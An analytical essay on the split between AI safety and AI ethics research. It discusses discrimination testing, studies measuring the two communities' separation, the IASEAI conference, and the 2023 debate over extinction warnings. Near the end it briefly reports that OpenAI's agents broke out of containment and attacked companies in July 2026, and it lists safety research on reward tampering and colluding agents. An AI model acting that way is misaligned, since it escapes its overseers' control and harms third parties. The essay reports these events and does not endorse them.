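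One explanation is that only governments can run some tests. A university can audit face analysis with public photographs, but it can't safely check whether a chatbot's instructions for making anthrax would work, and it lacks classified intelligence about who might try. The other explanation is that discrimination was illegal long before chatbots, so regulators and courts already deal with it.

The case of Pa Edrissa Manjang is a good test of the second answer. Manjang, who is Black, delivered food for Uber Eats in England. The app used Microsoft's face recognition technology to check his identity from photographs he took of himself. In 2021, Uber removed him from the platform, telling him that his photographs repeatedly failed to match. Manjang brought a claim for race discrimination, supported by his union and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's discrimination regulator.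 Uber tried and failed to have the claim thrown out, then settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. Uber maintained that people reviewed such decisions and that the software wasn't the reason he had lost access.

The system did help him, but only after more than two years. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the software discriminated, and the public never learned how often it failed for Black couriers compared with white ones. Other couriers with the same problem would have to start again. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI.

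A government laboratory could have supplied the missing figures. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many of them wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white. NIST also measured how often the algorithms failed to match two photographs of the same person, the error that wrongly locks out a courier. A state institute can therefore readily test for discrimination, and NIST, which houses the American centre, was doing so before the centre existed.

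The AI Security Institute doesn't have to do this work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff, and testing a courier app has little in common with testing whether a model can attack a network. Whoever does the work needs money and access to products. Regulators handle these harms, but they have far less money than the institute to find out how common they are. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had about £17 million a year to cover every kind of discrimination, roughly a quarter of the institute's budget. The government has promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change work.

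## How separate are the two communities?

Researchers divide the work much as security institutes and discrimination regulators do. Two large studies have tried to measure how far apart the two research communities are. One looked at who writes papers together, and the second looked at whether papers from one community discuss the other's ideas at all.

### Who writes papers with whom?

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including FAccT, AIES and the main ones on machine learning and language technology. They kept papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "facial recognition". Many of these papers were irrelevant, so they had a language model judge from each title and abstract whether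 the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of these judgements and agreed with 91% and 94% of them. The filtering left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know the network's homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. For example, four safety researchers and four ethics researchers might form ten writing partnerships, with four among the safety researchers, four among the ethics researchers and two between the two groups. Eight of the ten partnerships are within a community, so homophily is 80%. Whether that is high depends on what chance would produce. Eight people can form 28 pairs, and 12 of them are within a community, so random partnerships would give a homophily of about 43%.

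In the real network, which left out anyone with only one paper, homophily was 83.1%. If the authors had chosen partners without regard to field, it would have been roughly 50%. The figures for each community were lower, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because a link across the divide counts once in the total but counts against both communities. (In the imaginary network, each community has four links inside it and two across, so its own figure is 67%.)

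The 83.1% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. They called a paper "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all its matching keywords came from that field's list, and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, using all of that person's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
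| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Just over half of the people in the network were therefore mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their own definitions rule this out. A pure safety author has no paper with an ethics keyword, so they can't have written a paper with a pure ethics author, and homophily among pure authors would have to be 100%. The 17% of links that cross the divide must involve mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, and because these authors make up about half the network, a different rule could give a rather different figure.

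Half of these researchers are classed as mixed, but this also doesn't show that half work in both fields. One stray keyword is enough for someone to be classed as mixed, and people who publish more have more chances to use one. If 9.5% of papers are mixed, a person with five papers has about a 39% chance of having written at least one mixed paper, even if they pay no attention to the other field.

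Some of the keywords are debatable too. "Explainability" and "testing" are on the safety list, while "AI regulation" and "privacy" terms are on the ethics list. A paper on how to explain a loan refusal to the applicant could therefore count as safety, and a proposal to regulate models that might escape human control could count as partly ethics.

Even with perfect labels, it would be hard to say whether 83% is a lot. Roytburg and Miller found that it was far higher than in networks with randomly shuffled labels, but almost any division by subject would pass that test. For example, people who study images mostly write papers with each other, and this isn't considered a schism. Comparing safety and ethics with two subfields that get along well would be more informative.

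### Does the connection depend on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. They found that the 5% of authors with the most connections were on 88.1% of these chains. (In their abstract, they attribute these links to 5% of papers, but their detailed results count authors.) They concluded that contact between the fields is fragile because it relies on a few people.

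The shuffled networks undermine this conclusion. When the labels were random, the same 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the chains. After the 100 best-connected people were removed, the figures were 81.8% with the real labels and 77.5% with random ones. Almost all of the concentration would therefore exist even if the "safety" and "ethics" labels were assigned at random. In any research network, a few people have very many co-authors, and most short chains go through them.

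The distances between people are stronger evidence of a gap. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But pairs of ethics researchers were even less likely to be that close, at 15.0%, while the figure for pairs of safety researchers was 23.6%. AI ethics includes lawyers, social scientists and computer scientists who may have little reason to write together, so part of the gap between the two communities may reflect divisions within AI ethics.

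The study also leaves out preprints and forums. Someone who posts only on the Alignment Forum probably has less contact with AI ethics than someone who submits to a big conference, so the true separation could be wider than these figures show. But researchers can also read and use each other's work without writing together, which co-authorship doesn't measure.

### Do they discuss each other's ideas?

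Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of the 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with that of 1,780 safety papers. They took the safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. Unlike the co-authorship study, theirs included preprints.

They distinguished four ways a paper can deal with the other community, based on two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns or methods. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high.

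| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Among the other 163, confrontation was the most common mode for ethics papers and the least common for safety papers. A confrontational ethics paper might argue that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack.

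Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" partly as a refusal to talk, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on how a robot can avoid breaking a vase would count as disengaged, even though it has no particular reason to discuss racial bias. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field, which is perhaps normal for specialised research. Safety papers mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety, but usually only in passing.

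"Coexistence" is also a slightly odd label. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it for people who share a venue and talk past each other, but a paper must at least argue that the two fields' concerns are connected to get a high integration score. Some of the 72 papers in this group may therefore be more constructive than the label suggests.

The difference in confrontation comes from 26 ethics papers and six safety papers. It is statistically significant, but confrontation is rare in both communities. The difference may also depend on where people argue. FAccT and AIES publish essays and social criticism, which suit attacks on another field's assumptions, while a safety researcher who thinks AI ethics is trivial is more likely to say so on a forum or social media, or to ignore the field. The angry public exchanges over the 2023 open letter would not appear in this count unless somebody turned them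 into a paper.

### Can a language model judge the papers?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score each of 3,555 papers twice. They gave it a description of what each score meant and the full text of all but 19 papers. They chose a four-point scale because it has no midpoint, which a model may default to when it is uncertain.

They then scored 272 papers themselves to check the model. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two judges agree on 80% of papers but would have agreed on 60% by chance. Their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, so kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement.

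At first, kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, the two researchers read its reasons and changed their own scores if they found those reasons justified. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62. This procedure can correct mistakes, such as a missed passage, but the revised scores are no longer independent of the model's, so the first figures are the fairer test. They are mediocre, although the sample contained unusually many difficult cases because it included all 172 papers that the model had initially put in one of the three rare modes.

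The remaining 100 papers in the check came from the more than 3,300 that the model had labelled disengaged, and they are too few to rule out a small error rate. If the model had mislabelled 3% of those 3,300, it would have missed about 100 papers that did engage with the other field, which is a lot compared with the 163 it found. More than 90% of all papers would still be disengaged, so the overall picture is fairly reliable, although the exact share of each rare mode is not.

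These results are compatible with the large number of mixed authors, because a researcher can publish one paper on preventing jailbreaks and another on reducing bias without writing about how the two fields relate.

### What does each community study alone?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they discussed and the remedies they proposed. Some subjects appeared almost only in the ethics papers, such as participatory design and redress, which includes how someone can challenge an automated decision or change its outcome. Only the ethics papers gave much attention to software that manages workers or to companies collecting data without consent.

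Safety papers had their own subjects, including most of mechanistic interpretability and most of the ways people might lose control of AI. Safety researchers studied agents that tamper with their own reward signal, systems that repeatedly improve themselves, groups of AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't reflect how they reached an answer. Only safety researchers imagined what the world would look like after human-level AI arrived.

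Several subjects appeared in both, although the two communities usually had different questions about them.

| Shared subject | Typical concern in AI ethics | Typical concern in AI safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation | Whether people can understand a decision about them and act on it | Whether developers can understand, monitor and control a model |
| Benchmarks | Whether tests capture fairness | Whether tests capture robustness, misuse and dangerous abilities |
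| Governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether systems stay reliable and hard to misuse |
| Human values | How to represent people who disagree | How to make a system learn and follow preferences |

The division of topics between the two communities is approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list machine unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data, as exclusive to AI safety, but later cite a paper on it from the ethics conference AIES. One of them assigned the categories alone, reading only titles and abstracts, and gave each paper at most three. A safety paper that discussed redress for two pages near the end would probably not have been counted as covering redress.

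The 59 bridging papers, those that engaged most with the other field, were mostly about values. About 31% of them dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with training models on human preferences, compared with roughly 10% of disengaged papers for each. A bridging paper might take a safety method, such as training on people's rankings of answers, and discuss whose rankings the developer should use. None of the bridging papers covered making models robust against attack, compared with a fifth of disengaged papers.

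The same gap between talking about a problem and working on it appears with fairness. Papers in the three rare modes discussed discrimination as a risk somewhat more often than disengaged papers did, but were less likely to offer a way to reduce it. The differences are too small to be sure of, but they suggest that writing about how the fields relate is easier than doing an experiment that needs both.

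### A conference for both communities

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most ambitious attempt to bring the communities together. It grew out of the Bletchley summit. Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI, chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation whose director sits on IASEAI's council.

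IASEAI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known scientists to warn about human extinction from AI, as well as Kate Crawford, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, and Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's AI ethics team. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry (Center for AI Policy, *IASEAI '25*, 2025). The second conference, a year later, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries (Forbes, *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*).

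People from AI ethics also have a say in how the association works. Mitchell is on the council's community committee, as are Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's energy use, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has joined as an affiliate.

Some participants still thought that AI safety dominated. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a sociotechnical researcher thought that the opportunities for bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are the views of two of the 17 participants, but Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the IASEAI conference, so both people had probably engaged with it.

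The remark about money has some support. Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) announces a grant of $1.85 million for the association's general support, and the institute's 2026 notice adds another $1.95 million. The same nonprofit published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Nothing suggests that it chooses the meeting's speakers, but an ethics researcher who objected to the letter might reasonably wonder whether the meeting is neutral.

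The way a conference groups its papers can also keep the two communities apart. In *Mind the Gap!*, published in IASEAI's own conference proceedings in July 2026, Roytburg and Miller complain that the association's calls for papers tended to put safety and ethics into separate tracks. Someone could attend for three days and hear only familiar arguments. The German research centre DFKI helped to organise a workshop on working across disciplines at the 2026 conference, according to its *IASEAI'2026 Conference*.

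Smaller meetings have sometimes included more specific examples of joint work. At one event, described by Stanford Ethics in Society, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot, that members of the public had helped write online. A model trained on this list did modestly better on bias tests than one trained on the researchers' own list. At the same event, two Google DeepMind researchers described using focus groups of people from marginalised communities in the United States to draw up a set of rules. Both projects combine participation, which AI ethics developed, with alignment training, which came from AI safety.

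### Should the two communities join?

The best reason for the two communities to work together is that solving a problem one of them studies can create a problem the other studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. A safety team might consider such a method a success, and an ethics team might find the damage only after millions of people had used the model. They also cite a mathematical proof that it is harder to make a model both robust and private than to achieve either alone. A team that studies only one of these properties could easily underestimate how hard it is to have both.

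Each community also has tools the other could use. Roytburg and Miller suggest using mechanistic interpretability in audits. An auditor could look for signs that a hiring model was inferring applicants' race from other information, which might reveal a problem before anyone was turned down for a job. Participatory methods could help safety researchers decide whose values a model should learn. Researchers often need an answer before they can start training, and a few dozen contractors are unlikely to represent everyone's values.

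Roytburg and Miller also want shared benchmarks that would require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. A chatbot might block nearly every dangerous request but also refuse many harmless ones written in a particular dialect. It would score very well on tests of jailbreaking alone. A shared benchmark would reveal the problem, provided it reported the two results separately. If it combined them into one number, somebody would have to decide how many unfair refusals are worth one blocked attack, which would revive the communities' original disagreement.

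Their last argument is that separate fields give governments incomplete policy advice. They compare the *International AI Safety Report*, which they consider weak on bias, with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which has little on catastrophe and few technical solutions. They describe the documents fairly, but joining the fields might not make the advice more complete. Governments had their own reasons for narrowing their institutes' work, and researchers from both communities already advised some of them.

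The two communities also have good reasons to stay apart. Groups that work independently and start from different assumptions may notice what the other has missed. If they shared conferences, reviewers and funders, they could also come to share blind spots. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh support working together on particular problems, but they accept that merging the communities or their philosophies may be neither possible nor desirable. Confrontation can be useful too, because it forces people to say what they count as evidence and whose opinion they trust.

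Some disagreements would also remain however much the two communities cooperated. One is whether a company should release a powerful model for anyone to download. Many people in AI ethics worry about a few companies controlling the technology, which is a reason to release it, while many in AI safety worry that criminals would remove the model's safeguards, which is a reason not to. A joint team could measure both effects much better than either community could alone, but the company would still have to choose whether to release the model, and it couldn't take back copies that people had already downloaded.

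The funding imbalance makes a merger riskier for AI ethics. Its researchers could sit on every panel but have little influence over what gets funded. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may invoke the other community's concerns as cover without changing what they do. Bo and colleagues report a similar worry that unifying the field from the top could turn into gatekeeping. One of their interviewees wanted a more structured conversation about differences, but didn't expect the fields to "flatten their differences completely".

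Safety researchers have a more selfish reason to stay separate from researchers who study discrimination. After the American government cancelled grants related to diversity and misinformation, a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities might prefer not to connect the work with discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention protection from political polarisation as one advantage of disengagement. Disengagement may well protect a particular laboratory, but it also leaves researchers who study discrimination with fewer allies when they most need them.

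People can support the same policy without doing research together or taking a position on technical topics such as mechanistic interpretability. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement in favour of keeping humans in charge of AI, include the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, but also the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union.

The evidence seems to favour joint projects over a merger. These projects would address questions that neither community can answer well alone, such as how safeguards affect different groups of users. Roytburg and Miller propose conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both backgrounds. The mixed reviewers are a good idea, since they could catch mistakes that specialists in one field would miss. Compulsory co-authorship is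 more doubtful, because joint projects need people who want to do them. It would increase the number of links between the communities, but some sociologists would merely be added as authors to papers that engineers had already finished.

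## Does concern about advanced AI crowd out present harms?

The two communities argued mostly in public letters, newspapers and social media, and seldom openly in academic papers. The arguments were worst in spring 2023. Many people in AI ethics thought that warnings about future AI were taking attention and money away from people AI was already harming.

### Three statements in spring 2023

In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't stop. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public funding for technical safety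 research.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

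The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could be dangerous, though that paper had argued that language models understood nothing. On 31 March, the four researchers behind the paper responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but called much of the rest "fearmongering and AI hype". They objected that the letter ignored harms already happening: companies exploited workers and took people's data, synthetic media spread, and a few people gained more power.

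They wanted laws rather than a pause. The laws would make companies label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants who face automated border checks. In their view, people who spoke of "powerful digital minds" were blaming the software for decisions that its builders had made.

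The reply was a little unfair. The letter did discuss whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over all the jobs, and it opposed leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But it didn't mention the contractors who read violent text or the artists whose work the models were trained on. The same day, the Future of Life Institute called discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers "deeply concerning", and cited its support for the EU's AI Act.

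The third statement, on 30 May, was a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the text, which says the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Marian Croak, whom Google had put in charge of responsible AI after Gebru left. Meta's leaders didn't sign.

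A pause would have stopped the leading companies from training their next models. The one-sentence statement required nothing of them, which made it easy to sign but also to distrust. *Nature* responded with an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

### The distraction argument

The complaint is older than ChatGPT. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. After the letters of 2023, the argument went roughly like this:

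1. The attention, money and staff available for dealing with AI's harms are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of them.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.
4. AI companies gain, because their current products escape scrutiny.

Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that concern about advanced AI crowds out concern about present harms only if total concern stays roughly fixed. Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who has worked a little in AI ethics but sympathizes mostly with AI safety.

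Concern about extinction can appear to crowd out present harms when coverage is measured by share but not when it is measured by number of articles. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month on harms from AI, 80 about present harms and 20 about extinction. If the articles on extinction double and the total doesn't change, present harms lose 20 articles. But the new interest could also raise the total to 150. Present harms would then get 110 articles, more than before, even though their share would fall from 80% to 73%.

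### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of general AI

In 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a broader criticism in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They attributed companies' efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task, to seven overlapping movements that they called TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which aims to enhance people through technology, effective altruism, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres traced the ideas behind AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that much of that movement's racism and sexism survives among people trying to build AGI.

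In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises their evidence, which includes statements by leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. They also argue that nobody can design proper tests for what a system should and shouldn't do if its purpose is to do everything. In their view, calling the project "AI safety" lets a company claim to protect humanity while it sells an unsafe product.

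The engineering argument is the better one, and it doesn't depend on any connection between the field and eugenics. Many safety researchers would agree that companies can't test general models thoroughly. But a narrow purpose doesn't make a system safe either. Courts use risk scores for a specific purpose, and people still disagree about whether the scores serve it fairly.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, thinks the TESCREAL concept is useful for showing outsiders what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to transform the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting all of them, when someone can fear AI without wanting to colonise space. Brennan also thinks the real dispute is about facts, because a person who expects that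 within 30 years AI will threaten everyone alive has reason to worry about it without caring about the far future. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton deceptively. Hinton had said that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Gebru and Torres left out the end of his sentence, where he added that these problems were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

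If a prominent researcher has made racist remarks, that is a good reason to doubt their judgement about whose interests matter, but it is not evidence about whether an AI system could escape human control.

### The opposite complaint

Some people in AI safety think the risks of advanced AI are neglected in favor of present harms. Bristow and colleagues report that these people worry that working only on today's algorithmic harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. If controlling a very capable system takes years of research, that research has to start before the system exists, and so before it has harmed anyone.

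Häggström expected AI ethics and AI safety researchers to tell each other to scale back their work, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The safety researchers he spoke to had almost no complaints about ethics research itself, but they resented being told that their own work was harmful and should stop. Still, a community with more money has less need to ask its rival to scale back, and Bristow and colleagues mention people who dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as "pet issues".

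Häggström also complains that ethics researchers rarely explain why they think existential risk is negligible. He suggests, while admitting that he is speculating, that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to take seriously a danger that would kill everybody. This is much the same kind of argument that he dislikes in Gebru and Torres, since it explains people's views by their ideology instead of answering them.

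Häggström proposes that AI ethicists and AI safety researchers unite against accelerationists, but other alliances are possible. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an AI ethicist, argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI posed no existential threat. Torres groups safety researchers with accelerationists, because many people in both groups would welcome superintelligence if it were safe. Häggström concedes that the heads of the leading companies give this view some support, since they sign warnings about extinction and then race ahead with development.

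An alliance makes sense for policies that both communities want, such as liability and outside testing. But in the 2026 book chapter version of the essay, Häggström attributed the perceived conflict mostly to misunderstandings. That seems too hopeful, because people in the two communities can understand each other and still want a government laboratory to spend its budget on different tests.

### Does reading about extinction change what people worry about?

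In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly American and some British. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

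Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected opinions about immediate harms, compared with the control group.

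| Opinion about immediate harms | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| They are likely | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the number of tests. After this correction, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, which is consistent with the distraction argument, only just missed the usual threshold. It didn't recur in the third study, where the result was compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. Distraction may therefore still slightly reduce how seriously people take immediate harms. In all groups, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

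*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments can't show how years of news coverage would affect people's concerns.

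The experiments also used ratings, which don't make participants choose between harms. A participant can give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a government that spends money on one has less to spend on the other.

### Money, staff and laws

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the distraction question as still contested, and says that the survey experiments don't settle whether concern about advanced AI diverts funding, expertise and regulatory attention from present harms. Some evidence comes from an analysis by Grunewald, cited by Häggström, which found that after the letters of 2023, AI ethics gained attention and resources by several measures over the rest of that year. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so the letters may have had little to do with the gain. But the gain is evidence against a large and immediate loss.

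Similarly, the number of research papers on fairness and the number on safety both nearly doubled in 2024. Philanthropic money also looks less like a shared pool than the crowding-out argument requires. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had never worried about advanced AI, they would more likely have spent the money on more malaria nets than on audits of hiring software. The Ford and MacArthur foundations promised new money through Humanity AI two years after the extinction statement.

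Competition for people is more plausible, because a doctoral student writes only one thesis. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint from AI ethics that researchers concerned with advanced AI recruit college students more effectively. Even so, AI ethics hasn't run out of researchers, since FAccT received a record number of submissions in 2026.

Governments provide the best evidence for crowding out, since Britain's institute and the *International AI Safety Report* both now leave out bias. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a view from the House of Lords that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But those issues included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. By 2025, discrimination was competing for the government's attention with national security at least as much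 as with extinction.

The same article argues that neither a focus on extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms fits the situation of poorer countries well. Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which was a serious problem before language models existed.

In the United States, NIST dropped both AI safety and AI fairness from its research agreement in 2025. If the two were competing for a fixed budget, a cut to one should have helped the other. Officials' dislike of both subjects seems to have hurt fairness research more than fear of extinction did.

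In 2025, California's legislature addressed both catastrophic risks from advanced AI and present harms. It passed a law requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and another requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. It also passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. The governor vetoed that bill as too broad, a reason unrelated to catastrophic risk.

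### Do the companies gain from it?

A company that warns of extinction also advertises how powerful its product is. The warning may encourage politicians to treat its executives as indispensable advisers, and it can make a biased chatbot seem trivial by comparison. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that such talk could distract people if it is abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly plays down current harms. It accepts that executives could also distract people by resisting regulation while offering to regulate themselves. In June 2023, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act while Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

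But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that dealt only with catastrophes. If talk of extinction were mainly a way to protect current products, the companies should have welcomed it. They seem to dislike binding rules in general. *Examining Popular Arguments* offers a simpler explanation for why investment and talk of extinction grew together: ChatGPT caused both. OpenAI's old exit agreements also applied to criticism about any kind of harm.

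Competition to release products can crowd out work on present harms even when no one raises the risk of extinction. For example, Microsoft laid off its ethics team shortly before the pause letter appeared.

### What do they disagree about in 2026?

The argument of 2023 depended on a fairly clear line between existing and imagined harms, which is now much harder to draw. "Human-competitive intelligence" no longer sounds imaginary now that AI systems prove new theorems. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had real victims and were the kind of event safety researchers had warned about.

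Gebru and colleagues' point about responsibility still applies. A safety researcher would ask why the agents broke out and might describe what they were trying to do. An ethics researcher might object to that description and ask who decided to run the agents with so little containment and who will compensate the companies they attacked.

The two communities now also study some of the same harms, including chatbots that manipulate people or make them dependent, and criminal misuse of models. In March 2026, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI, with a focus on companion apps. The institute still has its older concern about advanced AI. Its September 2025 statement, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly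 agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Campaigners may have a tactical reason to talk about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their argument also weakens the idea that extinction has captured the public's attention.

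The overlap is only partial. Manipulation, dependence and hacking can affect almost anyone who uses a computer, so safety researchers and security officials can easily adopt them as concerns. Couriers who lose work because face recognition fails on darker skin have gained much less from the new interest. It is still reasonable to fear that concern about discrimination is being crowded out, even if talk of extinction is only a small part of the cause.
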